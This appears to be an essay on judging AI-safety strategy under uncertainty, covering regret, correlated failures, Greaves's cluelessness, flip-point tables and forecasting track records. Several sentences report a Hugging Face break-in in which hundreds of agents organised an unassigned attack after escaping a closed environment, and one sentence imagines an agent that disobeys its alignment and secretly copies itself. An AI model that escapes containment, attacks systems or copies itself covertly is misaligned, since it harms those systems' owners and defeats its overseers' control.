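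A grader who approves only of policies that both views support can therefore miss the ones that matter most. In an invented example, campaigners can pursue either transparency or a pause. Transparency cuts the risk by 0.1 points under both views. A pause cuts it by 10 points under the alarmed view and does harm worth 0.2 points under the calm one. Choosing transparency because both views support it has a largest regret of 9.9 points, under the alarmed view, while choosing the pause has a largest regret of 0.3, under the calm one. The calm grader could object that these numbers leave out dangers of a pause, such as giving governments too much power, and those dangers would need numbers too.

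Agreement can also reflect an error that both sides share. Dung and Mai make the equivalent point about safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail a tenth of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they always fail under the same conditions. Writers on both sides in Asterisk expected AI to work mostly as a tool until it could do virtually everything that people can. The Hugging Face break-in fits that shared forecast badly, because hundreds of agents organised an attack that nobody had assigned.

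### Whether long-run effects can be graded at all

A more basic objection is that nobody can foresee enough of a decision's consequences to grade it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, starts with someone who helps an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when many other people reach their destinations, and therefore which children some of them conceive. Those children will affect others for centuries, and these effects will probably be far larger than the benefit to the old lady.

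An action's effects also won't reliably cancel out. If an action had 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their total would typically be about 80 times the size of one effect. Greaves concludes that we can't have much more than 50% confidence that any act will have better consequences than another over all time. Anyone who tries to judge the 2017 grant by all its results faces the same difficulty.

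Judging by foresight avoids this problem. Helping the old lady could lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her could. The two possibilities therefore cancel out when we compare the expected value of each choice. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless.

*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetric, so there is no basis for assuming that they cancel.

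Disputes about lab engagement involve several effects at once. A safety researcher at a frontier lab may improve its models, speed up an AI race, make the company more respectable and help write better laws. A grader who assumes that preventing a catastrophe is good can avoid some longer-term questions by grading only the change in the probability of catastrophe. But the grader still needs a way to weigh one researcher's influence against a few days of lost preparation.

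One reply is that a rational person should settle on probabilities as best they can and calculate expected value. Verdicts will then differ between people, as they do on many uncertain subjects. Greaves accepts that this reply may be right. She also explores *imprecise credences*, in which a person holds a set of probabilities because the evidence doesn't favour any one of them.

Suppose a grader's probability that alignment is tractable covers the whole range from 10% to 60%. In the payoff table, engaging is then worth anywhere from −0.13 to +0.47, compared with zero for abstaining. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

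- Under a liberal rule, an option is acceptable unless some other option beats it at every probability in the range. Engaging and abstaining are both acceptable.
- Under a restrictive rule, an option is unacceptable if another beats it at any probability in the range. Neither is acceptable.
- Under a third rule, which she finds the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, it is indeterminate whether either option is acceptable.

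Outside work changes this result because it is worth between +0.06 and +0.36, which is better than abstaining across the whole range, so all three rules reject abstaining. The rules still don't determine whether outside work is better than engaging. A grader can therefore be justified in giving a firm verdict on one comparison even when they have no basis for judging another.

Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. Decisions about taxes, wars, jobs and having children have the same structure, and most people make them without feeling paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, judging by foresight may not avoid the problem either.

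### Reporting the flip point

A grader who can't justify a single probability can report the probability at which the verdict changes. In the payoff table, engaging is better than abstaining if the chance that alignment is tractable exceeds 21%, and better than outside work if it exceeds 42%. Readers can then apply their own probability. Similarly, Robalino and Lempert list the conditions under which combining taxes and subsidies works best.

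A single flip point can still depend on assumptions it doesn't show. The 42% threshold depends on engagement taking up half a month, and the next table shows how the threshold changes with that time.

| Preparation time lost | Engaging beats abstaining above | Engaging beats outside work above |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 11% | 23% |
| Half a month | 21% | 42% |
| One month | 36% | 63% |
| Two months | 56% | 83% |
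| Four months | 77% | Never |

The dispute about lost time matters to a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is tractable. For that reader, engaging is the best option if it loses half a month, but outside work is better if engaging loses a full month. A reader at 90% would engage in either case, and one at 10% would refuse even if engaging lost only a week, so more research into the lost time, within that range, won't change either reader's mind. All these conclusions depend on accepting the table's other payoffs, including the 0.60 for outside work.

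People can also state in advance what evidence would change their verdict. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who doubts that superintelligence is near promised to support some international agreement on alignment if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or put more than 20% of people out of work. The commenter would also accept serious proof that AI threatens security, such as an agent that disobeyed its alignment, escaped from its closed environment and secretly copied itself elsewhere.

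This promise makes it harder to change the criteria later, but its wording is open to dispute. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a closed environment, and the commenter had not said whether every part of the example was necessary. The choice of what to watch for also depends on a risk model. A grader who thinks alignment is hard would object that unemployment might not reach 20% until it was too late, or that a catastrophe could happen without it.

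### Using forecasts to choose between risk models

Scored forecasts could give graders a reason to trust one risk model more than another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the institute's 2022 tournament had answers by then. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture and underestimated progress in AI.

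| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results reflect the same surprise, that models improved faster than expected, so they aren't independent evidence. Counted as one event at the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, they favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence.

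They are also evidence about the speed of progress, not about whether faster AI will be hard to control. A grader who learns from them should expect powerful AI sooner, which raises the value of each remaining month. But the grader may have little reason to change *a*, the chance that a particular kind of safety work addresses the real problem. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these early questions and their views of long-term risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters on this subject get slow feedback and lack good short-term substitutes for the outcomes that matter.

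Later forecasts also missed mostly in one direction, by underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, experts had done better, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. If a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. One-year forecasts were sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, though the same forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

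A risk model can pass many of these tests and still reach a false conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which correctly held that more computing power would drive progress. But the forecast also estimated that AGI would arrive around the 2050s, which no longer seems plausible. So even when a model's premises are correct, the date or probability that a grader takes from it may be wrong.

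People with different views can also cite the same record as support. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks why growth and job losses haven't followed. A grader who expects a fast takeoff can answer that these effects come late, and one who sees AI as a normal technology can answer that bottlenecks outside the models are holding them back. A score can separate these views only if the graders had given different probabilities to something that people can already observe.

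*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* mostly did not name measures that would distinguish their two futures early, because their predictions for the next few years overlapped so much. Both teams are now working on such measures. The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1.
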